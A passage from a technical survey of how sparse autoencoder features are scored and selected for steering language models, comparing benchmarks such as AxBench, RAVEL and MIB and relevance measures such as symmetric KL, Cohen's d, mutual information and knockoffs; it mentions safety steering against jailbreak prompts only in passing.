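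Chanin's results partly conflict with the original results from 2024, when Karvonen and colleagues ablated up to 50 features at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and found that TPP rose on average as SAEs trained. Chanin ablated 50 or more features at layer 12 and found that TPP fell during training for every SAE tested. The two studies used different layers, SAE designs and lengths of training, so the cause of the conflict is unclear. Chanin advises against using either test.

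SAEBench's unlearning test is closer to steering, because it edits the running model in an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge of biology. The researcher discards features that are active too often on ordinary text, ranks the rest by how often they are active on biology text, and sets the top-ranked ones to negative values whenever they activate. To limit side effects, the test counts only settings that keep at least 99 percent accuracy on unrelated questions. The result is the lowest biology accuracy among those settings.

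### RAVEL and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) test side effects more directly by trying to change one fact about something without changing others. They run a model on "Paris is in the continent of", but replace the values of the chosen features with the values those features have in a sentence about Tokyo. With this replacement, the model should answer "Asia" but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The Cause score is the proportion of intended changes that happen, and the Isolation score is the proportion of other answers that stay the same. The final score, Disentangle, is their average.

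An edit that does nothing has a Cause of 0 and an Isolation of 1, so its Disentangle score, the average of the two, is 0.5. Moderate Disentangle scores are therefore less impressive than they look. The harmonic mean used in AxBench would give the same edit a score of 0. On the Gemma Scope SAE that Chanin tested, Cause was 0.676 and Disentangle was 0.706, which implies an Isolation of about 0.74.

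RAVEL also tests generalisation more carefully than AxBench. One split reserves a quarter of the entities, such as cities, for testing, and another reserves a quarter of the prompt templates. A set of features that works only for the entities or wordings used to choose it can therefore fail the test.

The original RAVEL chose SAE features by the weights of a linear classifier with a penalty that drives most weights to zero. The SAEBench version instead selects which features to replace with a mask trained for Cause and Isolation together. The classifier uses only recorded activations, while the mask is trained on the test's own outcome on training examples. An SAE could do well under one method and badly under the other, so their results are not interchangeable.

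*MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) also replaces features with values from another prompt, but it predicts the result with a small hand-written algorithm. One algorithm adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. For "17+25=" it carries a 1 and gives 42. Replacing that carry with the 0 from "30+47=" changes the algorithm's answer to 32. The benchmark then swaps the corresponding features in the language model and checks whether the model also outputs 32. The proportion of cases in which the two outputs match is the interchange intervention accuracy.

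Mueller and colleagues choose SAE features by training a mask to maximise this accuracy, and apply the same procedure to the plain coordinates of the activation vector. In Gemma-2-2B, on easy science questions, the SAE features averaged 70 percent across layers for the variable that holds the answer, while the plain coordinates averaged 82 percent. Because the selection procedure was the same, a poor relevance score is unlikely to explain the gap.

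A second part of MIB concerns circuits, which are sets of connections between a model's components. It measures how much of the full model's behaviour a circuit $\mathcal{C}$ recovers:

$$f(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the gap between the model's raw scores for two competing answers, $\mathcal{N}$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component ablated. Mueller and colleagues compute $f$ for circuits containing from 0.1 to 100 percent of the connections and plot it as a curve. The area under the curve is larger when the circuits include components that help the behaviour, and the area between the curve and 1 measures how closely the circuits match the full model. Because the circuits vary in size, the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary cutoff. Testing many sizes would also be useful when comparing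 top-$k$ feature sets.

Scoring a circuit's components one at a time can be misleading. On one task in Qwen-2.5, ranking connections by their exact individual effects gave a distance of 0.49 from the full model, while the best gradient estimates gave 0.01. The exact method used fewer examples because it was slow, which may explain some of the difference, but individual effects can also fail to predict what happens when many components change together. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked well for circuits in *MIB*'s first public competition. For individual variables, the gains came from non-linear ways of turning activations into features.

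The relevance score inside each test affects which SAEs do well:

| Test | Relevance score used | Edit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | Feature's description, or AUROC | Amplification | Ratings of generated text |
| Sparse probing | Difference in mean activation | None | Classifier accuracy |
| SCR and TPP | Attribution to a probe | Zero-ablation | Classifier accuracy |
| SAEBench unlearning | How often the feature is active | Negative values | Multiple-choice accuracy |
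| RAVEL, original | Linear classifier weights | Values from another prompt | Short answers |
| RAVEL in SAEBench | Mask trained on Cause and Isolation | Values from another prompt | Short answers |
| MIB, variables | Mask trained on the outcome | Values from another prompt | Short answers |

Suppose one SAE has a single broad feature for sentiment and another splits sentiment across ten narrow ones. Each narrow feature is active in few texts, so its difference in mean activation is small and the second SAE does badly at sparse probing with $k=1$. A trained mask can select all ten, so with it the second SAE may do as well as the first.

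### How the measure can change the winner

Using the same coefficient for every feature can reverse a comparison. Suppose that at a low coefficient, feature A gets AxBench ratings of 1 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 2 for fluency, while feature B gets 0, 2 and 2. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so A scores 1.5 and B scores 0. At a high coefficient, A's output becomes incoherent and scores 0, but B gets 2 on every rating. If each feature uses its own best coefficient, B scores 2 and A scores 1.5.

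The best coefficient also varies by layer. Wu and colleagues found that as the steering factor increased, relevance to the instruction always fell, while the concept rating rose and then fell in the earlier layers but mostly kept rising in the later ones. Tuning the coefficient is therefore fairer than fixing it, but it hides how fragile a feature is, because a feature that works at only one of 14 factors can score as well as one that works at ten.

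The number of features edited can also change which SAE scores best. In Chanin's artificial setting, the rank correlation between SCR and the true quality of an SAE was +0.65 with ten ablated features and −0.64 with 500, so the better SAEs tended to score lower when 500 features were ablated. The ranking of methods can also depend on whether results are averaged across layers or taken from the best layer. On the science questions in *MIB*, a method that learns new directions for the answer variable averaged 88 percent across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, against 82 percent for plain coordinates. When each method was scored at its best layer, plain coordinates reached 99 percent and the learned directions 94 percent.

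Evaluators also choose how much text to grade. Scoring only the next token takes little compute and avoids the randomness of sampling a long response. But when strong steering makes a model repeat one word, the first occurrence can look like a success. An attribute such as sentiment may also take a whole sentence to appear, and the next token may be "The" with or without steering. Scoring the full text covers both cases, but it takes more compute and relies on a grader that makes some mistakes.

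A third approach matches interventions by how much they change the model's output. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, measure the change on fixed development texts:

$$D(\alpha) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid c)\,\|\,p_\alpha(\cdot \mid c)\big)$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_\alpha$ are the model's next-token probabilities after context $c$, without and with steering respectively. Both are computed with the sparse features in place. This KL divergence compares the model's outputs, whereas symmetric KL, when used as a relevance score, compares a feature's activations with and without the attribute.

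Kaneko and colleagues try a range of coefficients for each method and interpolate to find the one that gives a chosen value of $D$. Their main comparison uses 0.05 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They then steer at that strength and measure the sentiment of 50-token continuations and accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. For every method, they weight all features by their difference in mean activation, so the comparison is between kinds of sparse features, not relevance scores.

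The paper's own method, which trains features to predict the next layer's features, came first in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task. The exception was sentiment in the small model Pythia-160M, where an SAE trained on the model's outputs did slightly better (0.158 to 0.152). The ranking was the same at the other two budgets, 0.01 and 0.10 nats. On the multiple-choice questions, the order was reversed. This could be because the answers were fixed rather than free text, but the steered attribute was also different.

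Matching by output shift would suit a comparison of relevance scores, because two steering vectors of equal length can change the output by very different amounts. But KL divergence counts wanted and unwanted changes alike. Two features can use the same budget even if one changes the sentiment and the other mostly damages the grammar, so grading is still needed to distinguish them. The budget also favours features that work with small pushes. If a feature needs a shift of 0.3 nats to produce the attribute, it will look weak at 0.05 nats, even if its text at 0.3 is fluent and answers the question.

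## Symmetric KL divergence and other measures of difference between classes

Many observational scores measure how much a feature's activations differ between two classes of text, one with the attribute and one without it. These scores can rank features very differently because the classes can differ in how often a feature is active, how strong its activations are, or whether it is ever active.

### KL divergence and its symmetric sum

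Let $P$ be the distribution of a feature's activation in texts with the attribute, and $Q$ its distribution in texts without it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_z P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

The logarithm measures how strongly an activation of $z$ points to the attribute, and the divergence is the average of that evidence over texts that have the attribute. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ usually changes the value, because the average then runs over the other class. Symmetric KL adds the two directions:

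$$J(P,Q) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_z \big(P(z)-Q(z)\big)\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

### A feature that is either on or off

The simplest version records only whether the feature is active. Suppose it is active with probability $p$ in texts with the attribute and $q$ in texts without it. One direction of the divergence is then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

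Older sparse autoencoders instead used this formula as a training penalty to keep each unit's average activation close to a target such as 0.2 (*A practical tutorial on autoencoders for nonlinear feature fusion*, 2018).

Adding the opposite direction and collecting terms gives

$$J = (p-q)\log\frac{p}{q} + (q-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} = (p-q)(\operatorname{logit}p - \operatorname{logit}q)$$

where $\operatorname{logit}p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log odds. So $J$ is the difference in frequency multiplied by the difference in log odds. Log odds change quickly near 0 and 1, which means that the same difference in frequency counts for more there. A feature that goes from 1 to 21 percent of texts has nearly four times the $J$ of one that goes from 30 to 50 percent.

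### Strength of activation

The on/off version discards the strength of each activation. If activations followed a normal distribution in each class, with means $\mu_P$ and $\mu_Q$ and variances $\sigma_P^2$ and $\sigma_Q^2$, symmetric KL would be

$$J = \frac{(\sigma_P^2-\sigma_Q^2)^2}{2\sigma_P^2\sigma_Q^2} + \frac{(\mu_P-\mu_Q)^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_P^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_Q^2}\right)$$

With equal variances, the first term disappears and the rest simplifies:

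$$J = \left(\frac{\mu_P-\mu_Q}{\sigma}\right)^2 = d^2$$

Here $d$ is Cohen's d, the difference in means measured in standard deviations. In this case, symmetric KL ranks features in the same order as $|d|$.

When the variances differ, $J$ is always larger than $d^2$ (taking $\sigma^2$ in $d$ as the average of the two variances), and it can be large even when the means are equal. A feature with the same mean in both classes but a standard deviation of 1 in one and 2 in the other has a $J$ of 1.125, the same as a feature with equal variances whose means lie 1.06 standard deviations apart. The first feature's activations are informative about the attribute, but they give no reason to push the feature up rather than down.

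SAE activations are far from normal, because most of them are exactly zero. A better model has the feature inactive with some probability and otherwise draws its strength from a distribution, $f_P$ with the attribute and $f_Q$ without it. Symmetric KL then splits into

$$J = (p-q)(\operatorname{logit}p-\operatorname{logit}q) + p\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_P\,\|\,f_Q) + q\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_Q\,\|\,f_P)$$

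The symmetric KL divergence is the sum of three terms. One is the on/off score, and the other two compare the feature's strength in the two classes when it is active, weighted by how often it is active. For a rare feature, the on/off score usually makes up most of the total. Estimating the strength terms also takes more data and more decisions, since the researcher has to fit a curve to the activations or sort them into bins.

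### Zeros, smoothing and sign

If a feature is active in one class but never in the other, $q$ is zero, the log odds of $q$ are minus infinity and $J$ is infinite. This happens often with an SAE, because most features are inactive on most texts. A feature active in 1 of 200 texts with the attribute then ties with a feature active in 180 of them, if neither is active in any text without the attribute.

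The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds a small amount to the counts or probabilities so that none of them is exactly zero. The amount added can change how features rank. For example, with 200 texts in each class, a rare feature might be active in 8 texts with the attribute and none without it, and a common feature in 120 and 40. Adding 0.5 to every count gives the rare feature a $J$ of 0.11 and the common one 0.71. Replacing the zero probability with $10^{-10}$, the sort of constant programmers use to avoid dividing by zero, gives 0.79 and 0.72, which puts the rare feature ahead.

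The rare feature may well also have nothing to do with the attribute. If a feature is active in 8 of the 400 texts at random, all 8 will have the attribute about once in 275 times. In a dictionary with 10,000 features this rare, about 36 would look exclusive to the attribute by chance. Heavier smoothing helps because it lowers scores based on only a few texts.

Symmetric KL divergence stays the same when $P$ and $Q$ are exchanged, so it doesn't show which class a feature is associated with. A feature for happy text and a feature for angry text can have the same score. The researcher therefore has to use another measure to decide whether to increase or decrease a feature, such as the difference in frequency or in mean activation between the classes. These two differences can have opposite signs if the feature is active more often but more weakly when the attribute is present.

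### Sparse Representation Steering

Sparse Representation Steering is a method for keeping a model's output safe by editing SAE features. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering*, used SAEs because the properties in an ordinary activation vector are hard to separate. Their first version, from March 2025, kept the features active in only one class. The second, from November 2025, located features using bidirectional KL, another name for symmetric KL.

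When features are either on or off, every feature that passes the one-class rule has an infinite $J$, as does any feature that is always active in one class but not in the other. Ranking by $J$ with very light smoothing therefore puts most of the one-class features at the top, with the frequent ones first, followed by features that are active in both classes. Heavier smoothing moves some of those shared features above the rare one-class features.

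The ranking is probably an improvement, because the one-class rule depends heavily on the amount of data. A feature that is active in 1 percent of texts without the attribute has a 37 percent chance of being inactive in all of 100 such texts, so it may well pass. With 1,000 texts, the same feature will almost certainly fail. An excellent feature for toxicity could fail because one news article quotes an insult.

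Different implementations of bidirectional KL can rank features differently. Each implementer must choose whether to use the strength of activations or only their presence, how much to smooth, and how many features to keep. A test of the two rules would have to hold these choices fixed to show whether the change in score itself improves steering.

### Differences in mean and in frequency

Simpler scores avoid the logarithm. The difference in mean activation, $\bar{z}^+ - \bar{z}^-$, combines two things that Gerlach (2026), in *Explaining and Steering Large Language Model Behavior via Sparse Autoencoders*, treats separately: how often a feature is active, and how strong its activations are when it is. If $c^+$ and $c^-$ are its average activations over only the texts where it is active, then

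$$\bar{z}^+ - \bar{z}^- = (p-q)\,\frac{c^+ + c^-}{2} + \frac{p+q}{2}\,(c^+ - c^-)$$

One term comes from the difference in frequency and the other from the difference in strength. The score is therefore highest for features that are both frequent and strong. The score also depends on each feature's scale, as Gerlach points out. A feature whose activations reach 100 can outrank one that separates the classes perfectly but never exceeds 5.

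Keeping the scale of the mean difference can be useful for steering. Multiplying each feature's mean difference by its decoder direction and summing over features gives exactly the difference between the two classes' average reconstructed activations. When all decoder directions have length one, ranking features by absolute mean difference selects the largest terms in this sum. Cohen's d discards this scale, so it can give a top rank to a feature that contributes almost nothing to the sum.

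SAIF, a method for steering how models follow instructions, uses a score of this kind: the difference in frequency, $p-q$. It favours features that are common in one class and rare in the other, however strongly they activate. A feature that appears in only one class gets no extra weight, since its score is just its frequency. The rare feature from the smoothing example would score 0.04, against 0.4 for the common one. Steering target atoms (STA) keeps only features that are high on both mean difference and frequency difference. This removes features whose high mean comes from a few extreme activations, as well as frequent features whose activations are too weak to matter. It also removes specialised features that are active in only a small share of the relevant texts, which is a real drawback in a wide dictionary, where feature splitting produces many such features.

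Gerlach's measure of strength alone is the relative gap

$$\frac{c^+ - c^-}{c^- + \varepsilon}$$

with $\varepsilon$ a small constant. It favours features that are much stronger with the attribute, even if they are rarely active. If a feature is never active without the attribute and the code records $c^-$ as zero, the score is $c^+/\varepsilon$, which is enormous. So the problem with zeros returns, and dropping the logarithm has not solved it.

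Gerlach's own proposal, the power score, handles this case better:

$$\frac{\bar{z}^+ - \bar{z}^-}{\bar{z}^+ + \varepsilon}\; p^{\,a}$$

The fraction cannot exceed 1, and for an exclusive feature it is almost 1, which leaves a score of $p^a$. The exponent $a$ then has much the same effect as smoothing in symmetric KL. If the rare and common features from the earlier example have equally strong activations, the rare one scores 0.04 and the common one 0.40 with $a=1$, compared with 0.72 and 0.63 with $a=0.1$. Two other variants combine the relative gap with the frequency difference, one using their harmonic mean and the other their ordinary average. The harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low, but the ordinary average can still rank a rare feature with very strong activations first because the relative gap has no upper limit.

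Gerlach treats each of these rankings as a list of candidates and suggests pooling the top features from several of them. A language model then examines the tokens that each candidate promotes and discards candidates that do not fit the concept. Steering results for the whole procedure therefore depend on this filtering as well as on the score.

### Cohen's d and a variant that depends on scale

Dividing the mean difference by a standard deviation removes the scale. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, rank features this way in diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly refining all positions of a text in parallel. Their version of Cohen's d is

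$$d_i = \frac{\bar{z}_i^+ - \bar{z}_i^-}{\sqrt{(V_i^+ + V_i^-)/2}}$$

where $V_i^+$ and $V_i^-$ are the variances in the two classes. Unlike $J$, it has a sign. It favours features whose activation is consistent within each class, and it stays finite for an exclusive feature unless the activations are constant in both classes. For a feature that is never active in one class and has the same strength whenever it is active in the other, $d$ equals $\sqrt{2p/(1-p)}$, so rare exclusive features score low.

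Zhou and colleagues compare sports with business news, positive with negative film reviews, and formal with informal writing. In each layer, they keep the 50 features with the largest $d$ in each direction, if they also pass a Mann–Whitney test. This test uses only the order of the activations, so a few extreme values cannot produce a significant result. Its statistic, divided by the number of pairs of texts, is the AUROC that AxBench used to choose features. The significance threshold is 0.01 divided by the number of tests (a Bonferroni correction). If the tests cover the 12,288 features of one layer in the smaller models, a feature needs a p-value below about $8\times10^{-7}$. They also switch off the SAE's rule that only the 32 largest features stay active, because it would bias the effect sizes.

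The test helps rule out differences due to chance, but with enough texts even a tiny difference passes it. At the deepest layer studied in the 124-million-parameter model MDLM, the largest $d$ for positive sentiment is 0.17. If activations were normally distributed, that feature's activation would be higher in a random positive review than in a random negative one only 55 percent of the time. The largest $d$ for negative sentiment is 0.30 in absolute value, and the tokens that feature promotes most are runs of exclamation and question marks. Angry reviewers may well use more of these, but adding exclamation marks is a poor way to make a review negative.

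In all four models, $d$ is two to three times as large for topic features as for sentiment features. To set steering strength, Zhou and colleagues measure the response to steering directly instead of using $d$, because the response's relationship with $d$ is nonlinear and varies by model.

A similar-looking score behaves quite differently. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, divide the absolute mean difference by the sum of the variances, without taking a square root:

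$$s_i = \frac{|\bar{z}_i^+ - \bar{z}_i^-|}{V_i^+ + V_i^-}$$

Doubling all of a feature's activations doubles the numerator but quadruples the denominator, so its score halves. If two features separate the classes equally well, this score ranks the one with weaker activations higher, while the plain mean difference ranks it lower. A feature that separates the classes almost perfectly still scores very high. Further down the ranking, how often a feature is active hardly affects its score. If the rare and common features from the smoothing example have the same strength $c$ whenever they are active, they score $1.04/c$ and $1.00/c$.

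Zhao and colleagues' method, SDCV, multiplies the activations of the selected features by a constant $m$ before computing an ordinary steering vector from the two classes. For difference-in-means, this adds $m-1$ times the selected features' mean differences, along their decoder directions, to the ordinary vector. SDCV raised steering success by 4 to 16 percent across six concepts. Since most of the original vector remains, this shows that emphasising the selected features helps, but not that they could steer alone.

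### Jensen–Shannon divergence

Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each class with the average of the two, $M = (P+Q)/2$, instead of comparing them directly:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

Because $M$ is positive wherever $P$ or $Q$ is, the score needs no smoothing and never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, applies it to on/off activity:

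$$j = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}$$

$$H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

When the classes are equally common, $j$ is also the mutual information between the feature's activity and the class. When $p$ and $q$ are close, $j$ is roughly $J/8$, so the two scores rank features alike. The rankings differ at extreme values of $p$ and $q$. On $j$, the common feature from the smoothing example scores about six times as high as the rare one, and no choice of smoothing constant can reverse that order.

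| Score | Features it favours | Treatment of a feature active in only one class |
|---|---|---|
| One-class rule | Exclusive, however rare | Always keeps it |
| Symmetric KL, on/off | Exclusive or nearly so | Infinite, or set by the smoothing |
| Mean difference | Strong and frequent | No bonus |
| Frequency difference | Frequent in one class, at any strength | Score equals its frequency |
| Mean and frequency together | Strong and frequent | Drops it if it is rare |
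| Relative gap in strength | Much stronger in one class, even if rare | Near-infinite |
| Cohen's d | Consistent within each class, on any scale | Low if it is rare |
| SDCV score | Consistent and weakly active | Almost the same at any low frequency |
| Jensen–Shannon, on/off | Frequent in one class and rare in the other | Finite, and rises with frequency |

### From class difference to the effect of a small push

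Morise does not simply take the features with the highest divergence. The framework, called DESSIRT, adds up $j$ over all features to get one number for the distance between a starting dataset and a target dataset, then estimates how a small push would change that total. Let $p_k$ be the frequency of feature $k$ in the starting dataset, $m_k$ the midpoint between that and its frequency in the target, and $w_k$ the row of the SAE's encoder that computes feature $k$. Pushing along the decoder direction $d_i$ changes the total distance at a rate proportional to

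$$t_i = \sum_k \tfrac12\,(\operatorname{logit}p_k - \operatorname{logit}m_k)\;p_k(1-p_k)\;(w_k\cdot d_i)$$

A negative $t_i$ means the push brings the activity closer to the target. The sum runs over every feature that $d_i$ affects through the encoder, so a feature can score well because its direction moves many others toward the target, even if its own frequency is the same in both datasets. The factor $p_k(1-p_k)$ comes from approximating each feature's frequency by a smooth S-shaped curve, and it gives the most weight to features that are active about half the time. A feature that is never active in the starting dataset drops out of the sum, even if it is common in the target, but the one-class rule would keep it.

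The score uses recorded frequencies and the SAE's weights, with no steered runs of the model. It models how an intervention would affect the SAE's features at the same layer, but not how it would affect the text that follows. One version of the algorithm, DESSIRT-1, uses only this rate of change. DESSIRT-2 adds a second-order term to account for how features already chosen interact with the next candidate, and it excludes candidates that would move activity too far from a general reference dataset.

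Morise tested DESSIRT-2 by asking a model for one question about a topic and steering the kind of question it wrote, such as one about causes or alternatives. On Gemma-2-9B, with 200 topics and seven kinds of question, DESSIRT-2 produced the intended kind 86.5 percent of the time at layer 20, against 85.8 percent for Morise's reimplementation of SDCV. At layer 31 the figures were 94.6 and 88.4 percent, but questions about scope accounted for about three quarters of that lead. The gap was wider on Llama-3.1-8B, where DESSIRT-2 did better on every kind except scope. Each result is the best over a range of coefficients and, for DESSIRT-2, also over two limits on how far it could depart from the reference. The two methods also weight their features differently, so the better choice of features may explain only part of the lead.

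A second experiment is more informative about selection. Morise built vectors of ten features each from harmful and harmless answers to harmful requests, then tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a model into complying. DESSIRT-1 had the best overall safety ratings among the steering methods, which included SDCV and a method based on mean differences. In a plot of each feature's frequency in harmful answers against its frequency in harmless ones, SDCV's top features lay far from the line where the two are equal, while DESSIRT-1's were spread across the plot, including near that line. Of DESSIRT-1's ten most influential features, four were active on dangerous content or on phrases of refusal or compliance such as "I cannot provide a". The other six were mostly active on phrases used to manage a conversation, such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". Ten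 features from one task are limited evidence, but any on/off score that depends only on a feature's own class difference would rank the features near the line close to the bottom.

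## Mutual information, correlation and probe weights

The Jensen–Shannon score in Morise's framework is a special case of mutual information, which measures how much a feature's activation reveals about the attribute. Write $Z$ for the activation and $Y$ for the presence of the attribute. Their mutual information is

$$I(Z;Y) = \sum_{z,y} P(z,y)\log\frac{P(z,y)}{P(z)P(y)} = H(Y) - H(Y\mid Z)$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the attribute before the activation is known, and $H(Y\mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty left afterward. Mutual information is zero only if the attribute and the activation are independent, so it detects any kind of relationship. Suppose a feature's activation is always 1 in texts with the attribute, and is 0 or 2 with equal probability in texts without it. The activation identifies the class perfectly, so mutual information takes its highest possible value,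 even though the mean activation is the same in both classes.

### The relation to symmetric KL

Let a fraction $\pi$ of the texts have the attribute, with $P$ and $Q$ again the activation distributions with and without it. Over all texts, the activation has the distribution $M = \pi P + (1-\pi)Q$. Substituting this into the definition gives

$$I(Z;Y) = \pi D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + (1-\pi) D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

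*Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets* (Ross, 2014) points out that this is a weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence. It cannot exceed $H(Y)$, which is 0.69 nats for balanced classes and 0.33 nats if a tenth of the texts have the attribute. The symmetric KL divergence $J$ has no upper limit.

For balanced classes, $J$ also limits $I$. KL divergence is convex in its second argument, so the divergence from an average of two distributions is at most the average of the two divergences:

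$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) \le \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

The same holds with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged. Averaging the two inequalities gives

$$I(Z;Y) \le \tfrac14 J(P,Q)$$

For unbalanced classes the same argument gives $I \le \pi(1-\pi)J$. A feature with a low $J$ therefore has low mutual information, but a high $J$ guarantees nothing. Two on/off features show how the order can reverse, even without any zero probabilities:

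| Feature | Active with the attribute | Active without it | $J$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.1% | 0.47 | 0.033 |
| B | 60% | 30% | 0.38 | 0.046 |

An activation of A is 100 times as likely in texts with the attribute as in texts without it, which counts as $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, of evidence in $J$. Mutual information compares each class with the mixture, which already contains half of $P$, so the same activation counts for at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Because of this cap, mutual information favours features that give moderate evidence about many texts over features that give strong evidence about a few.

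Mutual information also depends on how common the attribute is in the dataset. Adding texts that lack the attribute changes every feature's $I$ and can change the ranking, while $J$ stays the same apart from sampling error.

### Estimating mutual information

For an on/off feature, a researcher can calculate the plug-in estimate of mutual information by counting the four combinations of activity and label and putting the observed frequencies into the definition. To include activation strength, the researcher first has to sort it into bins, and the estimate depends on their size. Ross shows that bins holding very few texts make the estimate too high, and very large bins push it towards zero. In Ross's tests with 10,000 data points, the best size was about 100 points per bin for one pair of variables and about 600 for another, and there was no simple way to tell from the data which to use.

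Ross's alternative uses nearest neighbours instead. For each text $j$, the method finds the distance to the $k$-th closest activation among texts with the same label, then counts the texts of either label within that distance, $m_j$. With $N$ texts in total and $N_{y_j}$ sharing the label of text $j$, the estimate is

$$\hat I = \psi(N) + \psi(k) - \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big[\psi(N_{y_j}) + \psi(m_j)\big]$$

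where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large numbers. Take $k=3$ and two equal classes. If the third-closest text with the same label is also the third-closest overall, the classes are separate around that point, and it contributes about $\log 2$. If it is only the sixth-closest overall, the labels are evenly mixed and the contribution is close to zero.

Mutual information is harder to estimate for SAE activations because most are exactly zero and the rest vary continuously. Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2017) showed in *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures* that a popular nearest-neighbour estimator for continuous data does not converge to the right answer on such mixtures. Their own estimator counts tied values directly and uses nearest neighbours elsewhere. In their experiments, it did better than both binning and breaking ties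 with random noise.

Software does not always follow this advice. The *mutual_info_classif* function in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, uses three neighbours by default. According to its source file, *_mutual_info.py*, it adds a tiny amount of noise to continuous variables and replaces negative estimates with zero. If a researcher treats activations as continuous and doesn't first remove the features that are never active, those features become pure noise and some get positive scores.

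### Ranking 131,000 noisy scores

Plug-in estimates tend to be too high in small samples. Even if a feature is unrelated to the attribute, its observed frequencies will differ slightly between the classes, and any difference makes the estimate positive. The average excess is about $d/2N$, where $N$ is the number of texts and $d$ is the number of bins minus one, multiplied by the number of label values minus one. With 200 texts and two classes, this is 0.0025 nats for an on/off feature and 0.0225 for a feature with ten bins. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) gives the standard correction, which subtracts $d/2N$. If every feature has the same number of bins and texts, this doesn't change the ranking, because the same amount is subtracted from each estimate.

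A larger problem for selection is that the highest score among thousands of irrelevant features can be high by chance. If a feature is unrelated to the label, $2N\hat I$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. *Estimating the Directed Information and Testing for Causality* (2015) proves a version of this for Markov chains. Among 131,072 unrelated on/off features, the highest value of $2N\hat I$ would typically be about 20. With 200 texts, that is a mutual information of 0.05 nats, the same as for a feature that is truly related to the label and is active in about 66 percent of texts with the attribute and 34 percent of texts without it. With 4,000 texts, the highest mutual information among the unrelated features falls to 0.0025 nats.

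This calculation somewhat overstates the danger for an SAE, because many features are too rare to reach such scores. A feature that is active in 8 of 200 texts, all with the attribute, scores only 0.029 nats when the classes are equal in size. Shuffling the labels gives a more realistic threshold. *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars* (2019) describes shuffled data as a check on an estimator's bias, since the true value is then zero. For a ranking, the researcher can shuffle the labels many times, rescore every feature each time and record the highest score. If a feature's real score is higher than nearly all of these maxima, it is unlikely to be due to chance.

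### Knockoffs

Requiring features to beat the highest chance score is a strict standard, designed to exclude even one false selection. Someone choosing 100 features to steer may accept a few useless ones if their share is limited. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) uses a method called Model-X knockoffs to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of false selections among the selected features.

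The method creates an artificial copy of each feature, called a knockoff, without using the labels. The copies are correlated with one another and with the other features in the same way as the originals, but they carry no further information about the attribute. Enkhbayar then trains one linear classifier on originals and knockoffs together, with a penalty that drives many weights to zero. Each feature's statistic compares its weight $\beta_i$ with its knockoff's weight $\tilde\beta_i$:

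$$W_i = |\beta_i| - |\tilde\beta_i|$$

For an irrelevant feature, $W_i$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive values are due to chance. The procedure keeps features with $W_i \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{i : W_i \le -\tau\}}{\max(1,\#\{i : W_i \ge \tau\})} \le q$$

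and $q$ is the target false discovery rate.

Enkhbayar applied this procedure to sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using the small model Pythia-70M. The SAE had 32,768 features, too many to estimate their correlations stably, so Enkhbayar first kept the 512 with the highest average activation. At $q=0.1$, the procedure selected 129 of them.

The test doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the remaining 75 percent carry no relevant signal. A feature counts as a discovery only if it adds information beyond the other features, which is close to the classical idea of strong relevance, so two nearly identical features can both fail even if each predicts sentiment well. The guarantee also assumes that the distribution of the features is known, but Enkhbayar used a normal approximation, which fits sparse activations poorly. One of the strongest discoveries was active in only 5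 percent of sentences, and the first filter, which ranks features by average activation, is likely to discard many features like it.

### SPARE

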